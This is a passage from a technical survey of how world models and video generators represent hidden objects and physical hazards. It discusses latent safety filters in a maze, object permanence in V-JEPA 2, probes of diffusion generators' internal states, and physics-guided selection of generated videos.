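A refusal rate depends on both what a latent state contains and how easily a classifier can use it. When the researchers gave the same small classifier the simulator's full state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The separate encoder had presumably already computed some of the geometry, which made classification easier. The scene pairs are therefore cleaner evidence that the block was missing.

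The last column of the table comes from running the planner with each filter for 150 episodes, 109 of which had a reachable goal. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of these goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate encoder kept the success rate at 72% and cut wall and block contacts to 6% and 1%. The filter on the planner's own latent state also reduced block contacts, to 3%, but largely by stopping the ball. With this filter, the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

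The other two filters allowed wall contacts in 1% of episodes or fewer, so the separate encoder was not best on every measure. In this test, the separate encoder also used a different classifier, trained together with it, which separated 79% of the scene pairs. The calibration used random actions, so its guarantee doesn't strictly cover the actions a planner chooses.

These results come from one maze and one world model, and the first two latent states each come from a single training run. The poor result for joint training in particular may not generalise. In the cart-and-pole experiments of *Latent Safety Filters*, adding a safety term to the encoder's training cut the error in reading the cart's position from 14 centimetres to 0.6 without making the encoder worse at imitating the expert controller. But that encoder received the true physical state as its input, and the safety term had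 the cart's exact position as its target and ten times the weight of the imitation term. In the maze, the encoder had to find the block in an image, helped only by a safe-or-hazard label with a weight of one. A heavier weight, or a label that gave the block's position, might have worked better.

### Why small objects vanish

Researchers noticed that encoders could lose important objects well before anyone built these filters. In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) examined Dreamer, a world model that learns its latent state by reconstructing camera images. In five simulated robot tasks, small or thin objects that the robot needed did not appear in their correct positions in the reconstructions. They called this "object vanishing" and traced it to the pixel loss.

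An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels, and an object of 4 by 4 pixels covers 16 of them, or 0.4%. Suppose the model leaves the object out and each of those 16 pixels is wrong by an amount c. The mean squared error is then

16c² / 4,096 = c² / 256 = (c / 16)²

The loss would be the same if every pixel in the image were wrong by c/16. Training therefore rewards a slight improvement to the whole background as much as it rewards drawing the object.

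An object can be missing from a reconstruction because the decoder dropped it or because the latent state represents it poorly. Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, found evidence of the second cause. They trained Dreamer to move a robot arm to a visible target and varied the target's size. When the target was less than five pixels across, the model predicted its position poorly, and the policy, which works directly from the latent state, had difficulty reaching it. Giving the target more weight in the loss helped, but the best weight varied with the environment, and a designer has to know in advance which object to weight.

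Okada and Taniguchi removed the decoder and trained the latent state to tell different images apart, randomly cropping the images to make this harder. Their version outperformed Dreamer on the five tasks. But Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, point out that random shifts of this kind can also discard small objects. They built a set of tasks in which the important objects are only a few pixels wide. Their method, which uses neither a decoder nor random shifts, did substantially better than the alternatives, and adding random shifts made it significantly worse.

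Small objects can survive encoding. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) describes a video model whose encoder kept information about a ball only four pixels wide, although its predictor barely used that information.

Size is also a poor explanation for why the encoder discards the block in the maze. The block fills one cell of a five-by-five map, so it would cover about 4% of an image of the whole map, ten times as much as the 4-by-4 object. And the maze's world model has no pixel loss because it learns by predicting latent states.

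### What latent prediction keeps

A model that predicts its own latent states partly determines what it has to predict, so it can score well by keeping only what is easy to predict. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), who designed the world model used in the maze, prove how far this can go in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*.

They split a physical state into two parts. One part grows without limit unless a controller corrects it, like the tilt of a falling pole, and the other settles by itself. Suppose the encoder keeps only the settling part, and the other part doesn't affect it. The predictor can then forecast the next latent state with zero error. Training usually includes a second term that stops the encoder from giving the same output for everything, for example by requiring the latent states to follow a standard bell curve. A rescaled version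 of the settling part can meet that requirement. The training score is then as good as it can be, even though the latent state contains no information about the tilt.

Their remedy is to make another network reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. For linear systems, they prove that perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep everything the actions can change within that sequence. On a simulated cart and pole, the remedy raised a simple controller's success rate from 0% to 100%. Other planners had mostly succeeded without it, so the original latent state must have kept some of the seemingly missing information.

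The maze's world model uses this remedy, but its encoder still discards the block. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the ball cannot move the block. The block affects the ball's motion only when they touch, so knowing its position would rarely help to predict the next latent state or reconstruct the actions. Mootz and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results.

The encoder's loss of the block is puzzling because latent prediction has a reputation for favouring features that barely change. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) describes this tendency in its title, and *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) gives backgrounds and lighting as examples, which are easy to predict because they stay the same. A block that sits still for a whole episode should also be a slow feature. The encoder may have dropped it because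 the maze model reconstructs actions instead of using the usual term that spreads out the latent states. That term rewards any feature that differs between episodes, including the block's position, while action reconstruction mostly doesn't.

*JEPA-Bisim* deals with slow features by training the encoder to give similar latent states to situations that evolve in similar ways. This made planning more robust to background changes, but it could also make the encoder discard differences that matter for safety. A hot pan and a cold one move in the same way, so this training does little to make the encoder distinguish them unless the encoder also represents the burn that follows.

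*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that matching the latent states of successive views, while constraining the latent states to follow a bell curve, can recover every underlying variable of the world up to a rotation. An encoder that achieved this would discard nothing. The proof requires the variables to be independent, to follow bell curves and to have statistics that don't drift over time. It also requires the latent state to have exactly as many dimensions as the world has variables. It doesn't conflict with the result of Toso, LeCun and colleagues, which concerns latent states with fewer dimensions than the world and quantities that grow without limit. The LeJEPA proof doesn't cover the maze, because the block's position is one of seven cells and doesn't follow a bell curve.

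### Enough for the task, too little for safety

Control-sufficiency concerns only how well an agent can do its task from the latent state. Safety requires that whenever two physical states share a latent state, each action is either harmful in both or safe in both.

In the maze, the researchers counted a goal as reachable if the ball could get there without passing the block. The planner could therefore reach these goals without knowing where the block was, and it reached 72% of them without a filter. A filter with access to the full state raised this only to 74%, so the latent state seemed nearly adequate when judged by task success, even though the encoder had discarded the block.

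Kim also points out that two situations can lead to the same predicted observations but have different rewards, so a latent state can be good enough for forecasting but inadequate for choosing actions. The latent state can omit an action's harm to safety in the same way.

High reward is weak evidence about what a latent state contains. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three leading designs on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole. Some models earned high rewards even though their predicted latent states soon drifted away from what actually happened. The researchers then removed the parts of one design, TD-MPC2, that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with its predictions alone. The scores of the camera-based models fell sharply on two of the three tasks. The removed parts had been compensating for poor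 predictions, which a plan preview would have to rely on.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose a stricter standard, state sufficiency, which requires different physical states to have different latent states. Meeting it would be enough to represent any hazard that depends on the physical state, but this is difficult for an encoder designed to compress its input. Safety needs only a weaker standard, for which Wang and colleagues find promising methods but no general certificate. They also warn that a monitor can fail together with the planner if the two share a latent state or a sensor. The separate encoder in the maze avoids the shared latent state but still depends on the same camera as the planner.

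It is also sufficient only for the hazards in its labels. Mootz and colleagues labelled contact with walls and with the block, and the encoder learned to keep information that predicts such contact. If someone cut a hole in the maze floor, that training would not push the encoder to keep information about the hole, even if it were clearly visible in the image.

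## A hidden ball that the predictor loses

The maze's encoder had discarded the block before the predictor ran. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar found a case where the encoder keeps an object but the predictor loses it.

The tests used V-JEPA 2 as Meta released it, before any robot training. Meta trained it on videos with parts hidden. The encoder turns the visible parts into a grid of latent vectors, each covering a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over two frames, and the predictor predicts the vectors for the hidden parts. The tests involved no robot or plan, but a robot working around closed drawers and covered pans also needs to keep track of hidden objects, because its predictions depend on things it can no longer see.

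### Two worlds that differ in one strip

The researchers rendered short clips of a ball moving along a row at constant speed. Halfway through a clip, the ball either keeps moving or vanishes. The two versions form a minimal pair because they are identical up to that moment and afterwards differ only in the strip along the ball's path.

Next, the researchers hid the strip from that moment on and gave the encoder the rest of the video, including about half a second with the ball in view. The predictor then filled in the strip. The researchers kept both networks frozen, or unchanged. Finally, they ran the encoder on each complete version of the clip to get the latent vectors of the strip with and without the ball.

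Call the prediction ẑ and the two references z₁ (ball present) and z₀ (ball absent). The prediction counts as "present" if

‖ẑ − z₁‖₁ < ‖ẑ − z₀‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers, here taken where the ball should be.

P(present) is the share of scenes in which this holds, not a probability that the model assigns to any one scene, although Xie and Alanwar call it a belief. They computed it for each pair of frames, or once every 0.27 seconds. Each value comes from 60 scenes, which combine four ball sizes, three levels of visual distraction and five random seeds.

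Random guessing would score 0.5, but a predictor with no memory would score lower because it would fill the strip with background, which is closer to the world without the ball. The researchers therefore ran a control in which no ball ever appeared. They also scored a crude baseline that copies the last visible patches forward.

### Gone in 0.27 seconds

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes. The results for the middle one, called ViT-H, show the sharpest drop:

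| Seconds since the ball was last visible | Moving ball | Control with no ball | Moving ball, last view copied | Stationary ball | Stationary ball, last view copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 2.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

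For a moving ball, P(present) falls from 0.92 to 0.00 in a single step. It falls from 0.58 to 0.00 in the smallest model and from 0.98 to 0.17 in the largest, so a bigger model doesn't solve the problem. A bigger ball doesn't solve it either, since from half a second on, ViT-H kept the moving ball in 1% to 3% of scenes at every ball size tested.

In a second test, an opaque box closes over the ball, moves and later opens. The box stays in view throughout. When the box opened, P(present) was 0.05 if it had been closed for half a second, 0.02 after one second and 0.00 after two.

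The encoder did far better. A linear probe on its latent vectors detected a visible ball with 1.00 accuracy, even at the smallest size. The vectors for the closed box also encoded whether the ball was inside, with 0.91 to 1.00 accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds after the box closed.

In this comparison, the encoder got a trained probe but the predictor got only a fixed distance rule, which might seem unfair. Xie and Alanwar therefore trained a probe on the encoder's vectors for the hidden region and applied it unchanged to the predictor's output. When the box had been closed for half a second, the probe found the ball in one scene in 60 (2%). At longer delays, it never found the ball.

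### A trace that survives

The researchers stress that "lost" describes which world the prediction is nearer to, and that some information about the ball remains. To measure it, they projected the prediction onto the line between the two references:

α = ⟨ẑ − z₀, z₁ − z₀⟩ / ‖z₁ − z₀‖²

α is 0 at the world without the ball and 1 at the world with it. Half a second after a moving ball disappeared, α was 0.43 for the prediction, 0.14 for the control and 0.87 for the copied view. The prediction therefore kept (0.43 − 0.14) / (0.87 − 0.14), or about 40%, of what copying would have kept. Most scenes counted as "absent" because the prediction's α was below the midpoint of 0.5. For a ball in a closed box, the trace shrank from 41% of the copied view's trace after half a second to 14% after 2.93 seconds.

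The predictor's output still contained information about the ball, which a new probe trained on that output could detect. The probe distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from scenes where the box had never held one, with an accuracy of at least 0.99. It did equally well against scenes in which the ball left the frame just as the box closed.

### Present in one latent state and faint in the next

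This makes the case hard to classify. A specially trained function finds the ball in the predicted latent state, so the ball isn't strictly unrepresented, and the predictor may have lost very little information in these scenes, measured in bits. But a probe that recognises balls in the encoder's vectors finds almost nothing in the predicted state, because the remaining trace isn't in the form the encoder uses for a ball in that position.

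A plan preview would probably have the same problem. V-JEPA 2's image decoder learned only from the encoder's vectors, so it would most likely draw an empty box. A sharper decoder trained in the same way would not help much. A classifier trained on predicted vectors might help, but the evidence for that comes from uncluttered scenes made with one renderer, where the probe only had to distinguish two kinds of clip. Relying on such a faint signal in a real kitchen would be risky.

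An alarm that reads the present latent state looks more promising, because the ball is easy to find there. If the box held a knife and the robot planned to tip the box, the alarm could warn that the box isn't empty, but it wouldn't predict that the knife would fall out. A person or a separate rule would have to infer that from the warning and the plan.

Such an alarm might work better on the encoder's middle layers than on its output. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, 2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones. Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the layers and declined towards the output, which is what the predictor receives.

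The alarm would also work only for a few seconds after the ball is hidden. In these tests the encoder processes 32 frames together, a little over four seconds of video, so the vectors for the closed box can include information from earlier frames in which the ball was visible. Once those frames leave the window, none of the encoder's input shows the ball.

The robot version of the model, which Xie and Alanwar didn't test, has a tighter limit. *V-JEPA 2* explains that this version encodes each frame separately and plans from the current one. If the box is already closed in that frame, its contents are as invisible as the rice in the opaque bottle, and an alarm on that frame's latent state couldn't detect them. Engineers would have to run the encoder on a longer clip or store its output from earlier frames.

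The encoder can also lose a hidden object, even when it receives the whole clip. The researchers pasted images of coins onto open palms in real video and tried to detect them after the hand closed. Probe accuracy on the encoder's vectors for the hand was 0.75 to 0.89 while the palm was open and 0.56 to 0.59 once it had closed, where guessing gives 0.5. So the same model lost a ball in a rigid box mainly at the predictor and a coin in a hand at the encoder. A developer who finds where a model loses one kind of object can't assume that it loses every other kind at the same stage.

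### How much depends on the masks

In training, Meta hid about 90% of the frame, in blocks that stayed hidden for the whole clip. The main test hid only a strip, starting partway through the clip, and left the rest visible. The predictor had not been trained on that exact task, so the researchers tried versions closer to its training.

When they hid a block in every frame and let the ball approach it for 2.1 seconds, ViT-H scored 0.52 one step after the ball went in and at most 0.30 after that. When they also hid 90% of the surroundings, ViT-H kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds and still scored 0.90 at the end. The smallest and largest models still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

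Xie and Alanwar suggest that when most of the frame is visible, the predictor fills a gap from neighbouring patches at the same instant and makes little use of the past. In another test, which fits this explanation, they showed the ball again in the last four frames, and only the score for the adjacent step changed, from 0.00 to 0.15. But they present the explanation as a hypothesis, and some of their results complicate it. After another 16,000 training steps, again with masks that covered the whole clip, the smallest model had 1.1 to 1.6 seconds of memory for a moving ball, so the kind of mask can't be the whole cause.

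ViT-H made a different error after training on natural video with masks that covered only part of a clip. It mostly placed a moving ball where it had last been visible, as if the ball had stopped. A preview with this fault would show the hazard in the wrong place.

None of these memory tests hid whole future frames, which a plan preview has to predict with no visible neighbours at the same instant. ViT-H's better score with 90% of the surroundings hidden suggests it might retain more in that setting, but the results for the other two models don't suggest this.

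### Teaching the predictor that boxes keep their contents

The repair took only 3,000 training steps. The researchers rendered random scenes in which a ball entered a box, missed it or left the frame, and trained the predictor to fill in the inside of the box after it opened. P(present) for a ball in a moving box rose from 0.05 to 1.00 and stayed there at the longest delay tested, 2.93 seconds. The score for boxes that had never held a ball stayed at 0.00. The encoder remained frozen, so the predictor must have been using information that the encoder already supplied.

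The training and the test used the same renderer, which makes a perfect score less impressive. With natural video as the background, the score was 0.85 to 0.97. Xie and Alanwar describe what the predictor learned as a prior, a general expectation that hidden things persist. In one test, they hid the strip and then revealed it, empty, at the end of the clip. The retrained predictor still put the ball in the hidden part in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. A preview made from this predictor might keep showing a hazard that someone has removed. They also didn't measure whether the training weakened the model's other abilities.

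A standard benchmark would not have identified this repair. IntPhys-2019 pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, and a model gets a pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported 98% accuracy for the original V-JEPA and concluded that it understood object permanence. They also suggested, without testing it, that the model might struggle to predict the return of a red ball that was shown early and then hidden.

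Xie and Alanwar measured 84.2% for the released ViT-H, the same model that lost the ball in 0.27 seconds. Their box training raised this to 93.3%, which looks like confirmation until one compares the other training runs:

| Training for the ViT-H model | IntPhys-2019 score | P(present), ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 84.2% | 0.00–0.05 |
| Scenes with box masks | 93.3% | 1.00 |
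| Same scenes without box masks | 94.3% | at most 0.30 |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | at most 0.30 |

The predictor with the highest benchmark score still loses track of the ball in the box. Even training on objects that jumped about at random improved the score, though it teaches nothing about how objects move. Longer training on real hands, which also changed the encoder, taught the model to distinguish a hand that still held a coin from one whose coin had been taken away, although the evidence comes from only a dozen held-out clips. After that training, the benchmark score fell to about 30%, well below chance. A developer who chose between models by this benchmark could easily pick one that loses track of hidden objects.

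In *HERA*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026) left V-JEPA 2's original weights unchanged and added a small memory of earlier patches for the predictor to use. They argue that stored evidence helps only if it reaches the prediction that depends on it, which agrees well with the closed-box results. On IntPhys 2, a harder successor to the benchmark, the added memory raised accuracy only slightly, from 52.57% to 54.35%, where guessing gives 50%. This type of test is also a poor measure of memory.

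### Video generators that stop the world when the camera turns

Other designs also lose hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar ran a similar test on Cosmos-Predict1, an Nvidia model that generates video one piece at a time. They compared the likelihoods it assigned to a ball in the opening box and to a control in which the ball had left the frame. After about a second, the model assigned the ball in the box a higher likelihood in 97% of scenes if the box had stayed put, but in only 53% if the box had moved. VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, retained almost no information about the hidden ball in either its small or its large version.

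Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 video generators by turning the camera away during an event. In one example, the camera turns away from a cat that is about to jump onto a bed, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera turns back. Across 9,600 videos, when a model failed, the object usually reappeared in the same state as when it left the view. Scaling one family of models from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters lowered the score for the returning object's state from 0.66 to 0.62.

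Changes in place, such as an object folding or tipping over, were harder for the generators than changes of position. Many household hazards are changes in place. A stored 3D record of the scene helped the generators bring objects back into view but not update them, because it contains only what the camera had already recorded. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (2026) also warns that such memories are strongly biased towards static scenes.

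*World Observer* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this type rely on a vision-language model to judge the returning object, and that this model cannot verify where the object went while it was out of view. Lu and colleagues checked their automatic scores against 2,547 human verdicts, but the video doesn't show where in the generator the loss occurred. The generator's internal state may have the cat on the bed even when the rendered frames show it on the floor.

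## Video generators whose internal states hold more physics than their frames

We have to examine a video generator's internal states to tell whether it failed to represent the jumping cat's position or represented it correctly but drew the cat in the wrong place. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) examined these states in three generators and found that they separated possible events from impossible ones fairly well, even though generators of this kind often make videos that break the laws of physics.

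### Running a generator backwards

All three generators work by diffusion. An encoder compresses a video into a much smaller array of numbers, and a decoder turns such an array back into frames. The transformer between them is a network of about 30 blocks that run one after another. Developers train it on compressed videos mixed with random noise to predict the direction from the noise to the video. To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the predicted direction.

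A labelled test clip has no internal states of this sort, because the generator didn't make it. Esmati and colleagues recovered approximate ones by running the steps in reverse. They compressed a clip and then repeatedly computed

Z(t − Δt) = Z(t) − Δt · v(Z(t), t)

Here Z(t) is the partly noisy video at time t, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean clip, and v is the direction that the transformer predicts. An exact reversal needs the direction at the earlier point, which is still unknown, so the method uses the direction at the current one. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to the step size. Running the generator forwards from the recovered noise reproduced the original clip with minor flaws.

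The researchers ran 100 steps and recorded what every block computed. They averaged each block's numbers over the video and trained a linear probe on the averages. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The clips came from IntPhys and a similar benchmark, InfLevel. In the impossible ones, an object might vanish behind a screen or float without support. They trained the probes on 60% of the clips and tested them on the rest.

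### What the probes could read

Halfway through the reverse run, probes on the smallest generator, WAN-1.3B, classified 81.3% of clips correctly on average. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L classified 71.4% correctly. Each probe classified one clip at a time, so guessing would give 50%. The other two generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also beat every version of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE in the comparison.

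The ten-point gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because these figures average over all blocks. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 scored near chance on IntPhys in the first third of its layers and about 85% to 95% in later layers. WAN-1.3B's best block reached 88.9%. The two teams used different set-ups, but the two kinds of model look roughly equal at their best layers.

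In the generators, the signal was strongest in the middle and later blocks, peaking at block 22 of 30 in WAN-1.3B and block 17 of 28 in LTX-2B, and it persisted at almost every noise level. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with three kinds of probe, though they also concluded that intuitive physics isn't a single, uniform capability in these models.

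The states also contained physical quantities. Esmati and colleagues used simulated videos of a ball flying along a curve and trained linear probes to predict its starting position and velocity from the states. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.99 for position on all three generators. For velocity, they scored 0.88 on WAN-1.3B and about 0.99 on the other two. The velocity result is more interesting because the first frame already shows the position.

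Performance fell sharply on IntPhys 2, which has photorealistic scenes and moving cameras. Every model, whether generator or encoder, scored between roughly 55% and 68%. A working kitchen looks more like IntPhys 2 than like the simpler benchmarks, so an alarm built on these probes today would often be wrong.

### Present but hard to read

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the compressed video before the transformer processed it, and the probe scored 50%, no better than guessing. They concluded that the transformer itself constructs the physical signal. That is right if "signal" means something a linear probe can read, but the result doesn't show that the compressed video lacks the information.

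The decoder can turn the compressed video back into a clip in which a viewer can see the ball vanish. The reverse run adds no randomness, so every internal state is computed from the compressed video alone. By the data-processing inequality, the states can't hold more information about the event than the compressed video does. If half the clips are impossible and a probe of the states is right 81% of the time, the states must hold at least 1 − H(0.19) ≈ 0.30 bits per clip about the event, where H(0.19) is the uncertainty about an outcome with a 19% chance. The compressed video must therefore hold at least that much.

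A small example shows how a linear probe can miss a fact that is fully present. Let a be 1 if a ball is there before a screen comes down and 0 if it isn't, and let b be the same for the moment when the screen lifts. Nothing else moves, so the event is impossible when a and b differ. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "impossible" if the total is above zero. To get both impossible cases right, it needs

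w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0

To get both possible cases right, it needs

c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0

No choice of weights does both, even though a and b together determine the answer. If a later block computes |a − b|, a linear probe on that number is always correct. The block has only put existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

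A failed linear probe therefore shows that a harm is hard to read, at least for that probe, but the model may still represent it. Engineers may care more about whether the harm can be read than whether it is represented, because an alarm has to use a particular readout.

How well a probe can read the physics from a model's states can also depend on how researchers obtain those states. When Esmati and colleagues reversed WAN-1.3B in 20 steps instead of 100, probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, yet the recovered noise still reproduced the clip with only a mild loss of quality. They take this as evidence that the physics lies in the exact path from noise to video. But noise that can reproduce the clip must still contain the event. A simpler explanation is that large steps give the transformer inputs unlike those it normally processes, which changes how its states encode the event and makes it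 harder for the probe to read.

### Damaging one block at a time

A probe can read information that the generator never uses, so Esmati and colleagues tested which blocks affect the physics of the finished video. They regenerated scenes from their recovered noise while damaging one block at a time. At every step, they added random noise half as large as the normal variation in that block's output. They then ran the resulting video backwards through the generator and measured how far the probes' scores had moved towards "impossible".

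In WAN-1.3B, damage around blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect, although block 22 was the easiest to read. CogVideoX-2B was most sensitive to damage in its first few blocks, and LTX-2B to damage in its early and late blocks. The researchers suggest that physical structure forms early and becomes linearly readable only later.

The test can't fully establish this. Damage to an early block passes through all the later ones, so it may simply spoil the video more, and only the probe was used to assess the result. Still, while an alarm can use whichever block is easiest to read, the mismatch means that someone who wants to correct the video may have to intervene in a different one.

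### From benchmark clips to a generator's own mistakes

The impossible event in a benchmark clip is visible in its frames, so the main probes detected something in the internal states that an attentive viewer could also have seen. Showing that a generator's states hold more physics than its frames also requires evidence that its own videos contain physical errors and that its states encode those errors when they occur.

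The Physics-IQ benchmark uses real experiments, such as falling dominoes, which researchers filmed in two takes from three angles. A video generator receives the start of a scene and has to continue it for five seconds. Four measures compare where, when and how much things move in the generated video and the recording, and how closely the pixels match. A revised version, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), scales each measure by how well the second real take matches the first. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the recording as closely as a repeat of the experiment does.

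Current generators are far from that. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists scores of 26.5 for Sora 2, 31.8 for CogVideoX-5B, 32.2 for the 14-billion-parameter WAN 2.2 and 42.7 for the largest Cosmos 3 model. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) gives 51.1 for FLUX 3. A generator also loses points for a possible future that differs from the recorded one, so some of the shortfall may not be due to bad physics. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote 69 of the 198 scene descriptions because the originals didn't make clear what should happen.

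In *Proprio*, Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026) tested a generator on its own faulty videos. They added known noise to a compressed video, ran the transformer on it, and measured the error in the predicted direction. A low error means the video fits the patterns the generator has learned. They paired 45 real clips with videos of the same scenes in which the generator had broken some physical rule. The error was lower for the real clip in 37 of the 45 pairs (82%). The test was small, and its conditions were favourable because the researchers chose the pairs by hand and deliberately prompted some of the failures. The result is more impressive, though, because one might expect a generator to predict its own output better than a real recording.

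In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) found a weaker signal. They trained classifiers on the internal states of three generators, using each generator's own videos and human ratings of their physical plausibility. Given a random pair of one plausible and one implausible video, the classifiers scored the plausible one higher 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the smallest generator, the test set had only about 50 videos. Esmati and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues added random noise to each video instead of running the generation process in reverse, which may have weakened the signal. Ordinary generation errors are probably also harder to detect than the staged violations in a benchmark.

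So the internal states carry some warning that a video is faulty, but this is narrower than a warning of harm. In the kitchen example, a clean towel beside a pan is plausible if the pan is cold, so a plausibility detector would not flag the preview even if the real pan were hot. If the detector did flag a preview, it would show that the preview is wrong but not what will happen instead. None of these studies trained a probe to detect a harm.

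### How a rendering leaves things out

The preview's format can't show some facts. Colour frames, for example, don't show force or heat. Until the glass cracks, a gripper that is about to crush it looks the same as one holding it gently. If the preview ends before the glass cracks, even a perfect decoder would show nothing wrong, so the designer needs a second display, such as a force reading.

A still image also can't show speed. Joseph and colleagues could read an object's speed from the earliest layers of video encoders and its direction from about a third of the way in, so a latent state can hold both. V-JEPA 2's decoder, which draws single frames, would give the same picture whether a knife was sliding across a counter slowly or fast. Video helps only if the frames are close enough together. At four frames a second, a knife moving at 1 metre per second travels 25 centimetres between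 frames, so the video could miss the moment it passes someone's hand.

Generators also usually show one future out of many. Suppose a generator's videos of a plan end in a fire with probability p. The chance that at least one of n independent videos shows the fire is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, a single video shows the fire one time in ten, and 16 videos show it at least once 81% of the time. If p is 1%, all 16 videos miss it 85% of the time. The generator has learned the risk, but a viewer who watches one video sees only one outcome. Reporting the share of videos that end in fire would recover much of the missing information about the risk.

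Blur is harder to interpret because it can come from missing information in the latent state or from the decoder. An ideal decoder trained on squared pixel error would blur only what the latent state leaves uncertain, like the block in the maze. A real decoder may learn to draw small things late in training or never, so it can also blur something that the latent state represents exactly.

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, trained decoders on the frozen latent states of two planning models and drew the same unseen scene at several points during training. The pictures became steadily more accurate while the latent states stayed the same, so anything the early pictures got wrong and the later ones got right had been in the latent state all along. One of the test worlds, a grid map called Kingdom, has water squares that end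 the game if the agent steps on one. A half-trained decoder that blurred a water square into its neighbours would hide this hazard.

Their results also show that an accurate picture of the current scene offers limited reassurance, because it doesn't test the model's predictions. The decoder learned to draw the current scene well from the latent states of LeWM, one of the two models, but LeWM reached only 10% of the goals in Kingdom that were two steps away.

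A decoder fitted afterwards can translate only the kinds of state it was trained on. If its training images contained no burning towels, it never learned which numbers represent flames, and it will probably draw the most similar thing from those images instead. It can fail in the same way on predicted states, as with the faint trace of the ball in the closed box. A preview may also come from a separate network that depicts a different plan, in which case improving the decoder won't help.

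### Choosing and repairing videos with the internal signal

If a generator's internal states register bad physics, developers can use those states to get better videos from it. Hassan and colleagues generated 16 videos for each scene and kept the one with the lowest prediction error. This raised HunyuanVideo 1.5's score on the original Physics-IQ benchmark from 31.6 to as much as 36.1. They also adjusted the starting noise to reduce the error further, and the two methods together raised the score of a fast version of WAN 2.2 from 32.2 to 37.5. In a separate comparison of low-error and high-error videos, people judged the low-error video more physically plausible 67% of the time.

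The internal signal did only slightly better than an outside judge. The fast WAN 2.2 scored 35.1 with its own error as the signal and 34.7 with V-JEPA 2's prediction error. Using a general vision-language model as the judge barely helped. No judge can do better than the best candidate, which *GEOPHYS* (2026) uses as the upper limit when comparing such methods. Hassan and colleagues note that their method can't recover dynamics the generator never learned. It can therefore help with physics that is represented but unreported, but not with unrepresented physics.

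Tang and colleagues generated four videos in parallel and dropped the less promising ones partway through, before any frames existed. With CogVideoX-2B, this scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench, a test of 27 physical laws, compared with 0.370 for the published baseline. Dropping videos at random scored 0.490, so most of that gain has nothing to do with physics. Tang and colleagues credit this part of the gain to sampling several videos. But a video picked at random from four should score no better on average than a single video, so the published baseline probably used different settings. The fair comparison is between 0.490 and 0.515, a modest gain.

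They also steered the videos by nudging each step toward a higher classifier score. Choosing alone had done nothing for CogVideoX-5B, but steering helped it a great deal. Steering added nothing on the stronger WAN 2.1.

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* builds a readable state into the generator. The researchers gave the transformer eight extra slots, filled them with V-JEPA 2-style forecasts of the coming scene, and trained the slots to match what happened next. This raised the Physics-IQ Verified score of Cosmos 3 Nano from 30.2 to 36.0. Using the slots to choose among ten candidates raised it to 40.3. Oddly, the selection rule keeps the candidate whose slots have moved furthest from the original forecast. This works on these tests, but it isn't clear that it would favour the right future elsewhere.

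| Method | Generator | Test | Without the signal | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues: choose from 16 | HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Physics-IQ | 31.6 | 36.1 |
| Hassan and colleagues: choose from 8 and adjust | Fast WAN 2.2 | Physics-IQ | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| Tang and colleagues: choose from 4 | CogVideoX-2B | PhyGenBench | 0.490 | 0.515 |
| Tang and colleagues: choose and steer | CogVideoX-5B | PhyGenBench | 0.363 | 0.496 |
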